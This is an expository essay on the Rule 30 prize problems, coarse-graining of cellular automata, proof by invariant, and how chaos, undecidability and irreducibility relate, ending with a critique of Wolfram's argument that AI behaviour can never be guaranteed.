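Under Rule 30, a cell's new value is 1 if exactly one of these is true: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. From a single 1, the first three steps are:

```
start    0 0 0 1 0 0 0
step 1   0 0 1 1 1 0 0
step 2   0 1 1 0 0 1 0
step 3   1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1 and soon looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 in total for answers to three questions about it:

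1. Does the column never settle into a repeating pattern?
2. Do 0s and 1s occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does computing the nth cell take at least on the order of n steps?

All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a site about attempts to solve them.

On the first question, Wolfram reports that the column doesn't repeat in its first billion cells. He also describes a 1986 proof by Erica Jen that no two columns can both become periodic. The proof relies on running Rule 30 sideways. A cell, its right neighbour and the cell's next value determine its left neighbour, so two adjacent columns determine everything to their left. If both eventually repeated, every column further left would repeat from the same time onwards. But columns far enough to the left stay at 0 for more than a whole period after that time, then change to 1 when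 the pattern reaches them, which a repeating column can't do.

*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column can become constant if the starting row has at least one 1 but only finitely many. If a column stayed at 1, the sideways rule would force the column to its left to stay at 0. A column can stay at 0 forever only if the row has infinitely many 1s to the left, which is impossible when the pattern is finite. The proof doesn't cover any other repeating pattern, not even alternating 0s and 1s.

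For the second question, the first billion cells contain 500,025,038 1s and 499,974,962 0s. A fair coin would give an imbalance at least this large about one time in nine, so these counts are not evidence of bias. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if each cell in the starting row is random, with 0 and 1 equally likely, then the same is true of every later cell. This proof does not apply to the column that grows from a single 1, because that column involves no chance.

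The third question comes closest to irreducibility, but even a "yes" wouldn't show that simulation is the fastest method. Direct simulation takes on the order of n² cell updates, so a method that took on the order of n would still be a large shortcut. Wolfram calls the choice of n as the threshold somewhat arbitrary, but he suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible. He knew of no method that takes n to any power below 2, and Natal and Al-saadi's method isn't one, since it saves only a factor of log n. He also doubts that storing results, as Hashlife does, would help much, because all blocks of cells seem to occur about equally often.

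Researchers can rule out some very simple shortcuts. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers machines with a fixed number of states that read the binary digits of n, starting from the last, and then output the nth cell of the column. Any such machine that is right for every n needs at least 8,191 states. But no one has proved that the time needed to find the nth cell must keep growing with n. No one has even ruled out that the column starts alternating between 0 and 1 at some point after the first billion steps. From then on, a forecaster would only need to know whether n is odd or even.

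## What can be predicted or proved when there is no shortcut

Nobody knows a fast way to compute a distant cell in Rule 30's centre column. But forecasters rarely need every detail of a system, and an engineer may only need to know that a particular event never happens. We can sometimes answer these less detailed questions even when there is no shortcut to predicting the detailed behaviour.

### Merging cells into blocks

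Coarse-graining, the merging of detailed states, is only approximate in AI weather models. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, a short paper from 2004, looked for cellular automata in which it works exactly. They gave a fuller account in 2006 in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. For an automaton with two values per cell, their procedure is as follows:

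1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells, so that each block has 2ᴺ possible states.
2. For every combination of three neighbouring blocks, run the automaton for N steps and record the new state of the middle block. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so nothing outside the three blocks matters.
3. Choose a merging P, which gives every block state a label and gives at least two states the same label.
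4. Check that the labels of three neighbouring blocks always determine the middle block's next label. If two combinations have the same labels but lead to different ones, this merging fails, and one has to try another.

If the merging passes, the labels follow a cellular automaton of their own, B, which takes one step for every N steps of the original automaton, A. Running and then merging gives the same result as merging and then running:

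```
P(row after N × t steps of A) = (P(starting row) after t steps of B)
```

This holds for every starting row and every t.

Rule 146 is a good example because its patterns usually look random. A cell that holds 0 becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and a cell that holds 1 stays 1 only if both neighbours are 1. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three, with the label 1 for 111 and the label 0 for the other seven states. Here is a short run, with 0s on both sides of the starting pattern:

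```
          Rule 146, in blocks of three     labels
start     010 111 111 111 111 111 001      0 1 1 1 1 1 0
step 1    100 011 111 111 111 110 110
step 2    010 101 111 111 111 100 000
step 3    000 000 111 111 111 010 000      0 0 1 1 1 0 0
```

The labels always follow Rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. Checking all 32 possible patterns of five cells shows that Rule 146 produces three adjacent 1s only from five adjacent 1s. Those five must have come from seven, and those seven from nine. A block therefore holds 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks held 111 at the start.

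Rule 128 has a shortcut. A label is 1 after t steps exactly when it and the t labels on each side were all 1 at the start. So to find out whether a block will hold 111 after 3,000 steps of Rule 146, we only need to check whether it and the 1,000 blocks on each side hold 111 now.

How informative this is depends on the starting row. In a random row, the chance that seven given neighbouring blocks all hold 111 is about one in two million, so after nine steps nearly every label is 0. The forecast is correct, but for most blocks it only rules out 111, while the cells inside them keep changing in a way that looks random.

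### How many rules simplify

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They found none for the other 16, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 in Wolfram's numbering and the variants made by swapping left with right or 0 with 1. The 16 are not simply the most complicated rules, since Rule 154 belongs to class 2. Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether the failures had a deep cause, but suspected that they only lacked computing power.

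The search grows quickly, because there are 2 to the power 2ᴺ ways to assign one of two labels to each block of N cells. For N = 7, this is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) describes a program that rejects a whole family of mergings as soon as the labels they share fail the check. On a laptop, it searched all possible reductions of one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. It found no reduction for the same 16 rules, but nobody has proved that larger blocks would fail too.

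The figure of 240 also overstates how many rules became predictable, because some mergings only remove distinctions that don't affect later behaviour. With blocks of 12 cells, for example, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 block states of Rule 110, but the resulting automaton was as complex as the original.

Rule 110 also reduces to Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of five and labeled a block 1 if it was 01010 and 0 otherwise. The pattern 01010 can be in the starting row but can never appear later, because 0101 can only come from 111001, and the cell after it is then always 1. After one step of the new automaton, every label is therefore 0 and stays 0, as under Rule 0.

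The reduction is valid for every starting row but trivial, because it predicts only that no block will hold 01010. If the row encodes a Turing machine, the labels are the same whether the machine halts or runs forever.

Other reductions are more informative. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld labelled each pair of cells with the number of cars in it. The three labels change according to their own rule and show where the road is empty, where traffic is flowing and where it is jammed.

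Israeli and Goldenfeld also reduced a universal automaton, a 14-state design by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik that leaves some entries in its rule table blank. They filled the blanks with an instruction to keep the cell's present value. They then merged pairs of cells and got a four-label automaton in which nothing ever changes. Its labels record three kinds of lasting structure and ignore everything else. A universal system can therefore have features that are predictable forever, although here they chose part of the rule themselves.

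Surprisingly many mergings succeed, given how many checks each has to pass. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules reduce to a two-label automaton, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-state automata. Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute this to the structure of the table for large blocks, which is enormous but generated entirely by the original eight-entry table. They conjecture that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. But part of their evidence only counts patterns like 01010 that can never reappear, and such patterns guarantee only a reduction to the trivial Rule 0.

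Exact coarse-graining is much rarer in some other systems. *Renormalisation of Quantum Cellular Automata* (2024) studied rows of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and tried to merge every two cells into one cell and every two time steps into one step. This failed for most of the automata and worked only for those in which information stays where it is or moves rigidly along the row.

The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking any molecules, but it doesn't make it easier to predict where a particular molecule will be. The success of coarse-graining in gases also doesn't show that suitable variables exist for every system, and nobody has found any for Rule 30. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) therefore goes too far when it argues from the gas law that irreducibility merely reflects a failure to identify the right variables.

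### Prediction as a matter of degree

Tabatabaei Ghomi uses Israeli and Goldenfeld's results in a broader argument that a computationally irreducible process can still be predictable in the ordinary sense. The argument considers several interpretations of irreducibility and asks what each one really rules out:

| Interpretation | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm can decide halting for every program | One method that handles all cases | Several methods that each handle many cases |
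| No program's running time grows more slowly | A shortcut that keeps its advantage as time goes to infinity | A faster prediction over a limited time |
| The exact answer is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP | A fast exact method for all large cases, if P ≠ NP | A fast approximate answer |

A process that is irreducible in full detail may be reducible in a simpler, coarse-grained description. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out only predictions that must cover all cases, extend over unlimited time or be perfectly precise.

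No real forecast meets these standards, and forecasters grade their accuracy by degree. Meteorologists often use the Brier score. For each forecast, they take the difference between the probability given to each outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not), square these differences and add them up. The score is the average of these sums over all forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, it runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2.

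Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of ten rainy days on which two forecasters both predict rain on the same six days and sunshine on the other four. The forecaster who is always 60% confident scores 0.48, while the one who is always 90% confident scores 0.66, which is worse, because that forecaster is overconfident.

The argument is against a theory of emergence held by philosophers such as Mark Bedau, who call a phenomenon emergent if it can be derived only by simulation. If the derivation must be perfectly accurate, then every natural phenomenon is emergent. If less accurate predictions count, then an irreducible phenomenon may still be predictable.

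Tabatabaei Ghomi claims that irreducibility, however one defines it, disappears under coarse-graining. This is a good objection to inferring that a system is unpredictable because it is irreducible, but it doesn't show that a useful forecast exists in any particular case. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is the reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0, which is trivial, and Rule 30 has no known reduction at all.

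Some questions also have no helpful approximate answer. For example, a given cell in Rule 30's centre column is either 0 or 1. Someone who can't compute it and always forecasts a 50% chance of a 1 gets a Brier score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

### Rare events

A forecast can also be excellent on average and miss the one event that matters. Suppose a system does something disastrous on one day in 1,000. A forecaster who says every day, with complete confidence, that nothing will happen gets an almost perfect Brier score of 0.002 but misses every disaster. Tabatabaei Ghomi doesn't discuss rare events, and they are the best reason to doubt that graded prediction is good enough when safety is at stake.

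Coarse-graining can hide such an event completely. In Rule 146, the blocks 000 and 010 are both labeled 0, so swapping one for the other in the starting row never changes any label. When Israeli and Goldenfeld swapped blocks with the same label, the difference between the cells in the two runs spread without limit. If one of the affected cells controlled a valve, the coarse forecast would be the same whether the valve opened or stayed shut.

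A forecaster can't always solve this by giving the dangerous states their own label, because the resulting merging of states may fail the check. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that the system determines which mergings are valid, and observers can only choose among those.

Testing also cannot rule out rare failures. If a system behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still about 0.3% per trial. Ruling out failure entirely requires a proof that it never happens, which may be possible without predicting anything else about the system.

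### Proof by invariant

An invariant is a set of states that includes the system's starting state and from which no step leads outside the set. If every state in the set is acceptable, the system will always behave acceptably. Proving that a set is an invariant requires checking only the starting state and single steps from states in the set.

The interval from 0 to 1 is an invariant of the chaotic logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), meaning that a value that starts in the interval never leaves it. This is because x(1 − x) is between 0 and 1/4 whenever x is between 0 and 1. The proof holds for every future step, whereas an ordinary computer's forecast of the value fails after about 53 steps.

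The trivial reduction of Rule 110 provides a permanent guarantee about a universal system, although it is almost useless as a forecast. No step of Rule 110 can produce the pattern 01010, so a row that starts without the pattern will never contain it.

*Software in the natural world* (2024) treats an invariant quantity as a coarse-graining whose label stays constant. Its examples include labelling a row by whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Under Rule 60, for instance, a cell becomes 1 exactly when it differs from its left neighbour. If the row's ends join in a ring, the number of 1s after any step is even, because a trip around the ring passes from 0 to 1 as often as from 1 to 0.

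### A program with restricted outputs

Programmers can also design a program so that an invariant is easy to prove, whatever else the program computes. This one runs Rule 30 and prints one of two words at each step:

```
row = a single 1 among 0s
repeat for ever:
    update row by Rule 30
    if the centre cell is 1:
        print "left"
    else:
        print "right"
```

Predicting the trillionth word requires finding the trillionth update of the centre cell, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. But the program prints only "left" and "right", because its print instructions contain no other words. The same proof would work if a programmer replaced Rule 30 with a calculation that nobody understood, as long as it could only choose between the two instructions. The proof would fail if the calculation could also overwrite the program in memory.

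The guarantee covers only the property that somebody specified. Suppose the words steer a vehicle, and 20 lefts in a row would be dangerous. If the centre column behaves like a series of coin tosses, a run of at least 20 lefts begins about once every two million steps, and the proof doesn't rule this out. The programmer could add a counter that forces a "right" after 19 consecutive lefts. It would then be easy to prove that 20 lefts in a row never occur, but a forced right turn might be dangerous too.

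Restricting the words a program can print doesn't fully restrict what its output can communicate, either. The program never prints the digit 7, but someone who reads "left" as 1 and "right" as 0 can read three lefts in a row as 7 in binary. Anyone who wanted to prevent that would have to specify a different property.

### Tucker's proof about the Lorenz attractor

Proving an invariant took much more work for Lorenz's 1963 equations. Simulations suggested that trajectories stay in a bounded region and that nearby ones separate exponentially, but for decades nobody could prove that the attractor was chaotic. In 1998 Stephen Smale included the problem in a list of mathematical challenges for the next century. *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) solved it with a computer-assisted proof.

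Tucker looked at the points where trajectories pass downwards through the plane z = 27. Each crossing point determines the next one, so the problem becomes one of finding a region of the plane that contains the next crossing of every trajectory that starts in it. Tucker divided the plane into squares 1/128 wide and started with just one of them. The program then did the following:

1. It took a square and calculated a set of rectangles certain to contain the next crossing of every trajectory from that square.
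2. It added to the region any new square that these rectangles touched.
3. It repeated this for the new squares until there were none left to add.

The calculations used interval arithmetic, as Jones's proofs about a language-model loop did, so rounding errors couldn't invalidate the result. The program finished with 7,260 squares on one branch of the region, and the symmetry of the equations gave the same number on the other. In Tucker's coordinates, all 14,520 squares fit inside a larger square 12 units wide and cover less than 1% of it. A trajectory that starts in this region can therefore cross the plane downwards only within the region, however far ahead we look.

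Tucker had to treat trajectories near the origin separately. They slow down there, and a few approach the origin forever without returning to the plane, so a step-by-step calculation might never finish. Whenever a trajectory entered a small cube around the origin, he used formulas with proven error limits to calculate where it would leave. The statement about the next crossing excludes the trajectories that never return.

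The same program proved that the system is chaotic. For each square, it followed a narrow range of directions and calculated how much small differences in those directions grew by the next crossing. To Tucker's surprise, the differences shrank in some places. But after an initial stretch, every endless series of crossings divides into pieces of at most 31 crossings, and a small difference grows by a factor of more than 2.79 over each piece. The computation took about 100 hours on 20 machines and established that trajectories separate exponentially and never leave the region.

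A computer-assisted proof depends on the program being correct, and Tucker found and fixed some bugs in his original code. *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2018) repeats the computations with a new program and proves that program correct in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The new computations confirmed the region and the growth factors but didn't cover Tucker's formulas for the cube around the origin.

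Tucker proved that the attractor persists if the coefficients in Lorenz's equations change slightly. But the theorem applies only to those equations, which are a very crude model of the atmosphere, so it guarantees nothing about real weather.

### Finding an invariant and checking it

The property we want to prove is often not itself an invariant. Suppose a number starts at 1 and increases by 2 at every step, and we want to prove that it never equals 10. The set of all numbers other than 10 doesn't work, because it contains 8, and adding 2 to 8 gives 10. The set of odd numbers works, because adding 2 to an odd number gives another odd number. Someone has to think of using odd numbers, but the proof is then easy to check.

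Coarse-graining has the same imbalance. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to assign two labels to blocks of seven cells. But Song and Grochow note that checking any one of them against a proposed new rule involves 2³ᴺ cases, where N is the number of cells in a block, so blocks of seven require only about two million.

But checking an invariant isn't always easy. If a logical formula describes a set of n-bit states, confirming that no step leaves the set is coNP-complete in general. The proofs above are easy to check because their sets are simple or, in Tucker's case, because a computer can check one small square at a time.

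No method can find a checkable invariant for every system that has the desired property. The set of all states a system reaches is always an invariant, but there may be no way to describe it that makes the two checks possible. Suppose a fixed algorithm could check a suitable invariant for every machine that never halts. A program could then decide the halting problem by running a machine while searching for an invariant, because either the machine would halt or the search would find one. No program can decide the halting problem, so some machines never halt but have no invariant that the algorithm can check. Engineers can often avoid this difficulty by choosing the invariant first and building the system around it, as in the program that prints only "left" and "right".

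## Which of these notions implies which

Undecidability, intractability, chaos and computational irreducibility all make systems hard to predict, but in general none of the four implies any of the others. Some implications do hold for particular kinds of system, and noise can remove undecidability.

### Chaotic but decidable

The full shift is one of the simplest chaotic systems. Its states are endless rows of 0s and 1s, and each step deletes the first symbol, shifting the rest one place to the left. The distance between two rows is 2⁻ⁿ if they agree on exactly the first n symbols, so each step doubles the distance between two nearby rows. The horseshoe map also shifts its rows of labels by one place, but those rows run in both directions.

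In Delvenne and colleagues' framework, a question specifies only the opening symbols of a row and asks whether some row with that opening behaves in a certain way. Such questions are easy to answer for the full shift. For example, a row that starts with 0110 can reach one that starts with 111, because any row that starts with 0110111 does so after four steps. If the question adds conditions, such as never having two adjacent 0s on the way, an algorithm can draw a finite diagram of the permitted moves and look for a path. The full shift is therefore decidable as well as chaotic.

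The reason is a property called shadowing. Suppose someone computes a trajectory and makes an error smaller than δ at every step. A system has the shadowing property if, for every ε, there is a δ small enough that some exact trajectory always stays within ε of the erroneous one. In the full shift, a small error can change only symbols far along the row. Writing down the first symbol of the erroneous trajectory at every step therefore gives a row whose exact trajectory stays close to the erroneous one.

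Delvenne and colleagues proved that no symbolic system with shadowing is universal. (A symbolic system is, roughly, one whose states are rows of symbols and whose rule an algorithm can compute.) To find out whether any trajectory leads from a starting set U to a target set V, run two searches side by side:

1. Look for an exact trajectory from U to V.
2. Divide the states into finitely many small regions, draw an arrow wherever a step with an error below δ could lead, and look for a path from U to V. If there is none, stop. Otherwise, repeat with a smaller δ.

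If an exact trajectory from U to V exists, the first search finds it. If none exists, then for some δ no erroneous trajectory gets from U to V either, because an exact trajectory would have to shadow any that did. The second search then stops.

An algorithm can also decide questions about endless behaviour, such as whether a trajectory can stay in some region for ever, if one can compute a suitable δ from ε. This is possible for the full shift and the horseshoe. Delvenne and colleagues built a system that has shadowing but for which no algorithm can compute δ from ε, and some questions about its endless behaviour are undecidable. So a system can be undecidable without being universal.

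All this depends on specifying only finitely many symbols of the starting row. Suppose we instead specify the whole infinite row, and it lists what a universal Turing machine does at each step of a run. Deciding whether the symbol for halting ever reaches the front is then as hard as the halting problem. Delvenne and colleagues exclude such questions because the shift computes nothing here and only reads the row.

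*The computational capacity of the Logistic family* finds that questions about most chaotic maps of the form x → ax(1 − x) are easy to answer. The questions concern a sequence of 0s and 1s, made by starting at x = 0.5 and writing 1 after each step if the new value is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. For almost every a, chaotic or not, an algorithm that can look up the digits of a can decide in polynomial time whether a given word of 0s and 1s ever appears in the sequence. In a typical chaotic case, it only has to compare a word of m symbols with roughly the first m symbols of the sequence, even though the question is about the whole infinite sequence.

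### Undecidable but not chaotic

A counter machine has a finite number of internal states and a few counters, each holding a whole number. At each step it can check whether a counter is zero and add or subtract 1. Marvin Minsky proved that some counter machines are universal, so no algorithm can determine, for every pair of configurations, whether the first leads to the second.

But counter machines are not chaotic. Two different configurations differ by at least 1 in some counter or have different internal states, so a forecaster can know the present configuration exactly. Counter machines also don't meet Robert Devaney's widely used definition of chaos, which requires, among other things, that some trajectory lead from any region of states to any other. A single configuration counts as a region here, so every configuration would have to lead to every other, which would put them all on one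 repeating cycle. That is impossible because a cycle is finite and there are infinitely many configurations.

Delvenne and colleagues proved that every undecidable symbolic system has at least one sensitive state. A state is sensitive if, for some fixed distance, there are states arbitrarily close to it whose trajectories later move at least that far from its own. If no state were sensitive, then at any level of detail the states would fall into finitely many groups, and the members of each group would stay together forever. The system would behave like a finite machine, and an algorithm could follow each group until it started to repeat.

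Counter machines fit into this framework if a counter can hold infinity and large numbers are treated as close to it. A machine that keeps subtracting 1 until its counter reaches zero will stop if it starts from any whole number, however large, but will never stop if it starts from infinity. Infinity is therefore a sensitive state. Chaos in Devaney's sense requires much more, since it makes every state sensitive.

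Within the logistic family, universality does require chaos. *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* proves that a universal map in the family must have positive topological entropy, meaning that the number of distinguishable trajectories grows exponentially with their length. If the entropy is zero, either the sequence of 0s and 1s eventually repeats, or the parameter *a* has one special value. For that value, we can generate the sequence by starting with 1 and repeatedly replacing every 1 with 10 and every 0 with 11. In either case, an algorithm can tell which words appear in the sequence.

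### Chaotic and undecidable

Delvenne and colleagues also constructed a system that is both chaotic and universal. Its states are endless rows of 0s, 1s and separators, and each step again deletes the first symbol. A row is allowed to contain a 0 followed by n 1s, t + 1 more 0s and another 1 only if a particular universal Turing machine halts on input n in fewer than t steps.

For example, if the machine halts on input 3 after 10 steps, at least 11 more 0s must come between 01110 and the next 1. If it never halts on input 3, no 1 can follow 01110 until a # appears. An algorithm can check whether a given finite word is allowed by running the machine for a limited time.

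The system is chaotic because each step doubles small distances and a # lets any allowed word follow any other. It is universal because questions about reachability can encode whether the machine halts. For example, some row that starts with 01110 reaches one that starts with 001 before a # comes to the front exactly when the machine halts on input 3. Questions of this kind are undecidable in general. Without the condition about #, such a row always exists, so plain reachability is decidable in this system.

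The system lacks shadowing because small errors can erase information it needs to keep. Suppose the machine never halts on input 3. After the steps have deleted the block 111 and left a long run of 0s, a tiny error far along the row can add a 1. The new row is allowed, since nothing in it records the 3, but no exact trajectory behaves this way. Some researchers had proposed that complex computation occurs at the "edge of chaos", between simple and chaotic behaviour. Delvenne and colleagues suggest that "edge of shadowing" would describe it better.

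### Irreducibility and the other three

Irreducibility doesn't imply undecidability. For example, the version of `contrary` with a clock runs a program of length n on that program's own text for 2ⁿ steps, then gives a different answer. It always halts, so we can answer any question about its output by running it. But no program that always finishes within 2ⁿ steps gives the same answers, so nobody can speed it up by much more than the overhead of the simulation. It isn't chaotic either, because it always stops. Like the speed-up limit for universal machines, this example doesn't show that any particular run lacks a shortcut.

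Undecidability doesn't imply irreducibility. In the universal chaotic system above, someone who has the starting row can find the state after t steps by skipping the first t symbols, but it is undecidable whether any allowed row with a given opening behaves in a certain way. The undecidability of the halting problem does rule out a computable limit on how long a program can run before halting, if it ever halts. If an algorithm could compute such a limit for every program, we could decide halting by running the program for that many steps.

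Chaos doesn't imply irreducibility either. The logistic map x → 4x(1 − x) is chaotic, but if it starts at sin²θ, its value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). A forecaster needs about n binary digits of θ to use this formula, but with those digits can calculate the value at step n without calculating the steps before it.

Intractability is also separate from the other notions. By definition, a class of questions can't be both undecidable and intractable. Irreducibility doesn't imply intractability, because if we set the clock in `contrary` to n³ steps instead of 2ⁿ, the program still can't be sped up much, but it runs in polynomial time. Intractability doesn't imply irreducibility either. Suppose the best method for an intractable problem takes about 2ⁿ steps and a programmer uses one that takes 4ⁿ. The problem is still intractable, but the program has a shortcut that is about 2ⁿ times faster.

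| Pair | Does the first imply the second? | Does the second imply the first? |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos and undecidability | No: full shift | No: counter machine |
| Chaos and irreducibility | No: x → 4x(1 − x) | No: `contrary` with a clock |
| Chaos and intractability | No: full shift | No: `contrary` with a 2ⁿ clock |
| Undecidability and irreducibility | No: universal chaotic system | No: `contrary` with a clock |
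| Undecidability and intractability | No, by definition | No, by definition |
| Irreducibility and intractability | No: `contrary` with an n³ clock | No: a wasteful program |
| Universality and having a sensitive state, in symbolic systems | Yes | No: full shift |
| Universality and positive entropy, in the logistic family | Yes | No: almost every chaotic map in the family |

### Reachability with noise

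Moore's particle can compute only because its exact position encodes an unlimited amount of information, which any noise would destroy. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (Bournez and Campagnolo, 2009) describes a popular conjecture that undecidability therefore disappears in realistic, noisy systems. Whether this is true depends on how one defines noise and robustness.

Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, proved a version of it, extending earlier work by Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani. Suppose that noise can move the state by any distance less than ε at every step. A system is robust, in their sense, if every target that noisy trajectories can reach for every positive ε is also reachable without noise. Reachability between points with rational coordinates is then decidable, provided that:

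- the states form a closed box with rational corners;
- the rule takes rational points to rational points, and an algorithm can compute it; and
- there is a limit to how much a single step can stretch small distances.

The proof again uses two searches. One runs the system and stops if the system reaches the target. The other covers the box with small balls and draws an arrow from one ball to another if a step with a little noise could lead from the first to the second. It stops if no path of arrows leads from the start to the target, and otherwise tries again with smaller balls. In a robust system, an unreachable target stays unreachable if the noise is small enough, so the second search eventually stops. The balls reachable from the start then form an invariant that excludes the target, much like Tucker's squares.

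Blanc and Bournez also bounded the memory this takes. If the rule is computable in polynomial time and noise of size 2⁻ᵖ doesn't change the answers, where p is at most a fixed power of the question's length, then reachability is in PSPACE. The diagram may contain exponentially many balls, but a computer doesn't have to store them all. To look for a path of up to 2ᵏ arrows, it can try each ball as a halfway point and check the two halves one after the other, reusing the same memory, so it stores only about k balls at a time.

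*PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) proves that the problem is also PSPACE-complete when the target is a small box, even for smooth rules built from a short list of simple functions. The proof encodes a Turing machine with limited memory in a few numbers, writing its tape symbols as the base-4 digits 1 and 3. Numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so a small error can't turn one into the other. If the machine uses S squares of tape, the codes of different configurations are at least 4⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ apart. Blanc chooses the noise small enough that the accumulated error stays below this gap.

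As S grows, the gap shrinks towards zero, so the method can't protect a machine with unlimited memory. Blanc concludes that the hardness result still holds when robustness is assumed, but undecidability doesn't.

The precision required is still far beyond any physical system. For 100 squares of tape, the guaranteed gap is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and Blanc's proof uses noise below 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷¹. With a fixed amount of noise, an observer can reliably distinguish only a limited number of states in a bounded system. Bournez and Campagnolo cite a theorem by Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen that bounded noise reduces many kinds of analog computer to finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no other memory.

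Many easy systems aren't robust in Blanc and Bournez's sense. For example, if a rule leaves every number between 0 and 1 unchanged, 0 never reaches 1, but repeated small pushes can move it there however weak the noise is. The chaotic logistic map isn't robust either. If it starts at exactly 0, it stays there, but the slightest noise lets it escape. So although robustness guarantees decidability, its absence doesn't imply undecidability.

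### Undecidability that survives noise

Other definitions of robustness don't guarantee decidability. Bournez and Campagnolo discuss one for timed automata and for hybrid systems, which combine digital control with continuous motion. It requires a system that accepts a trajectory to also accept all sufficiently similar ones. Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin proved that major undecidability results about hybrid systems still hold for systems robust in this sense.

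Random noise has a different effect. Asarin and Pieter Collins studied Turing machines with a small amount of random noise and found that their power corresponds to a class of problems, some of which are harder than the halting problem.

The boundedness assumption also matters. Bournez and Campagnolo describe differential equations that simulate a Turing machine despite small errors in both the starting state and the equations. Whole numbers encode the machine's configuration, so different configurations stay at least 1 apart however much tape the machine uses, but these numbers can grow without limit.

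Digital computers also keep their states well separated. Their circuits repeatedly restore each signal to a clear 0 or 1, so small errors don't accumulate. Adding memory means adding components rather than packing more digits into the same voltage. Small noise alone therefore wouldn't make the halting problem decidable for a digital computer with unlimited memory. A real computer's memory is finite, which makes halting decidable, though deciding it often takes an infeasible amount of computation.

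### Can an algorithm tell whether a system is chaotic?

*Decidability of chaos for some families of dynamical systems* (Arbieto and Matheus, 2002) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every real a between 0 and 2, whether the map x → 1 − ax² has a positive Lyapunov exponent. These maps are the logistic maps in different coordinates. "Algorithm" here means a program for the Blum–Shub–Smale machine, an idealised computer that stores real numbers exactly and adds, multiplies and compares them in single steps.

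The proof uses the shape of the set of chaotic values. Any run that halts makes finitely many comparisons, so the inputs that follow the same path through the program are described by a finite list of polynomial inequalities and form finitely many connected pieces. There are at most countably many possible paths, so any set the machine can decide has at most countably many connected pieces.

The chaotic values of a don't form such a set, because they split into too many pieces. Every interval, however short, contains values for which the map has an attracting cycle and isn't chaotic, so each chaotic value is a separate piece. The chaotic values also have positive total length, so there are more of them, and therefore more pieces, than there are whole numbers.

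The result depends on the definition of chaos. If chaos means positive topological entropy, the same machine can decide which maps are chaotic, because entropy never decreases as a increases and the chaotic values of a therefore form a single interval.

The result also depends on the model of computation. By the same argument, a Blum–Shub–Smale machine can't decide whether a real number is rational, because the irrational numbers form too many separate pieces. The theorem doesn't show that the problem is undecidable for an ordinary computer given the value of a as a fraction.

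It also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular map is chaotic. For a = 2, the map is x → 4x(1 − x) in different coordinates, and its exponent is ln 2. But if we know a only from a measurement, we can't be certain that the exponent is positive, because the range of possible values always includes some with an attracting cycle.

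## Arguments that AI behaviour cannot in principle be predicted or verified

Several writers have used undecidability, irreducibility or intractability to argue that nobody can predict what an advanced AI system will do, or prove that it will behave well. Most of them start from a correct theorem or a plausible conjecture about one kind of question, then draw a conclusion about another. We can find where the question changes by checking which systems and which property each argument covers, how far ahead and how exact the prediction must be, and what the forecaster knows about the system.

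### Wolfram on guarantees

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, considers someone who wants to set up an AI so that it will "never do anything bad". His argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that uses the full power of computation behaves irreducibly, or works in an environment that does.
2. The only way to find out what an irreducible system does is to go through the same computation.
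3. So nobody can ever guarantee what such an AI will do.

Stephen Wolfram argues that we cannot guarantee what AI systems will do because they are computationally irreducible. The premise that they are irreducible rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is a conjecture. Even if we grant the premise, the conclusion doesn't follow. Irreducibility means there is no shortcut to predicting a system's exact course, even when we know its rules and starting state. A guarantee concerns one chosen property, which we can sometimes prove without predicting the exact course. For example, a program that runs the cellular automaton Rule 30 and prints "left" or "right" depending on the result may well be irreducible, but it is easy to prove that it never prints any other word.

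Wolfram concedes that an irreducible system may have particular reducible features "one can be sure about", such as a cell at the left edge of a pattern that is always black. He writes that every irreducible system has infinitely many such features. His argument then supports only the weaker claim that nobody can guarantee everything about an AI. The person in his example wanted only one guarantee, that the AI "never does anything bad", and irreducibility alone doesn't settle whether that guarantee is possible.

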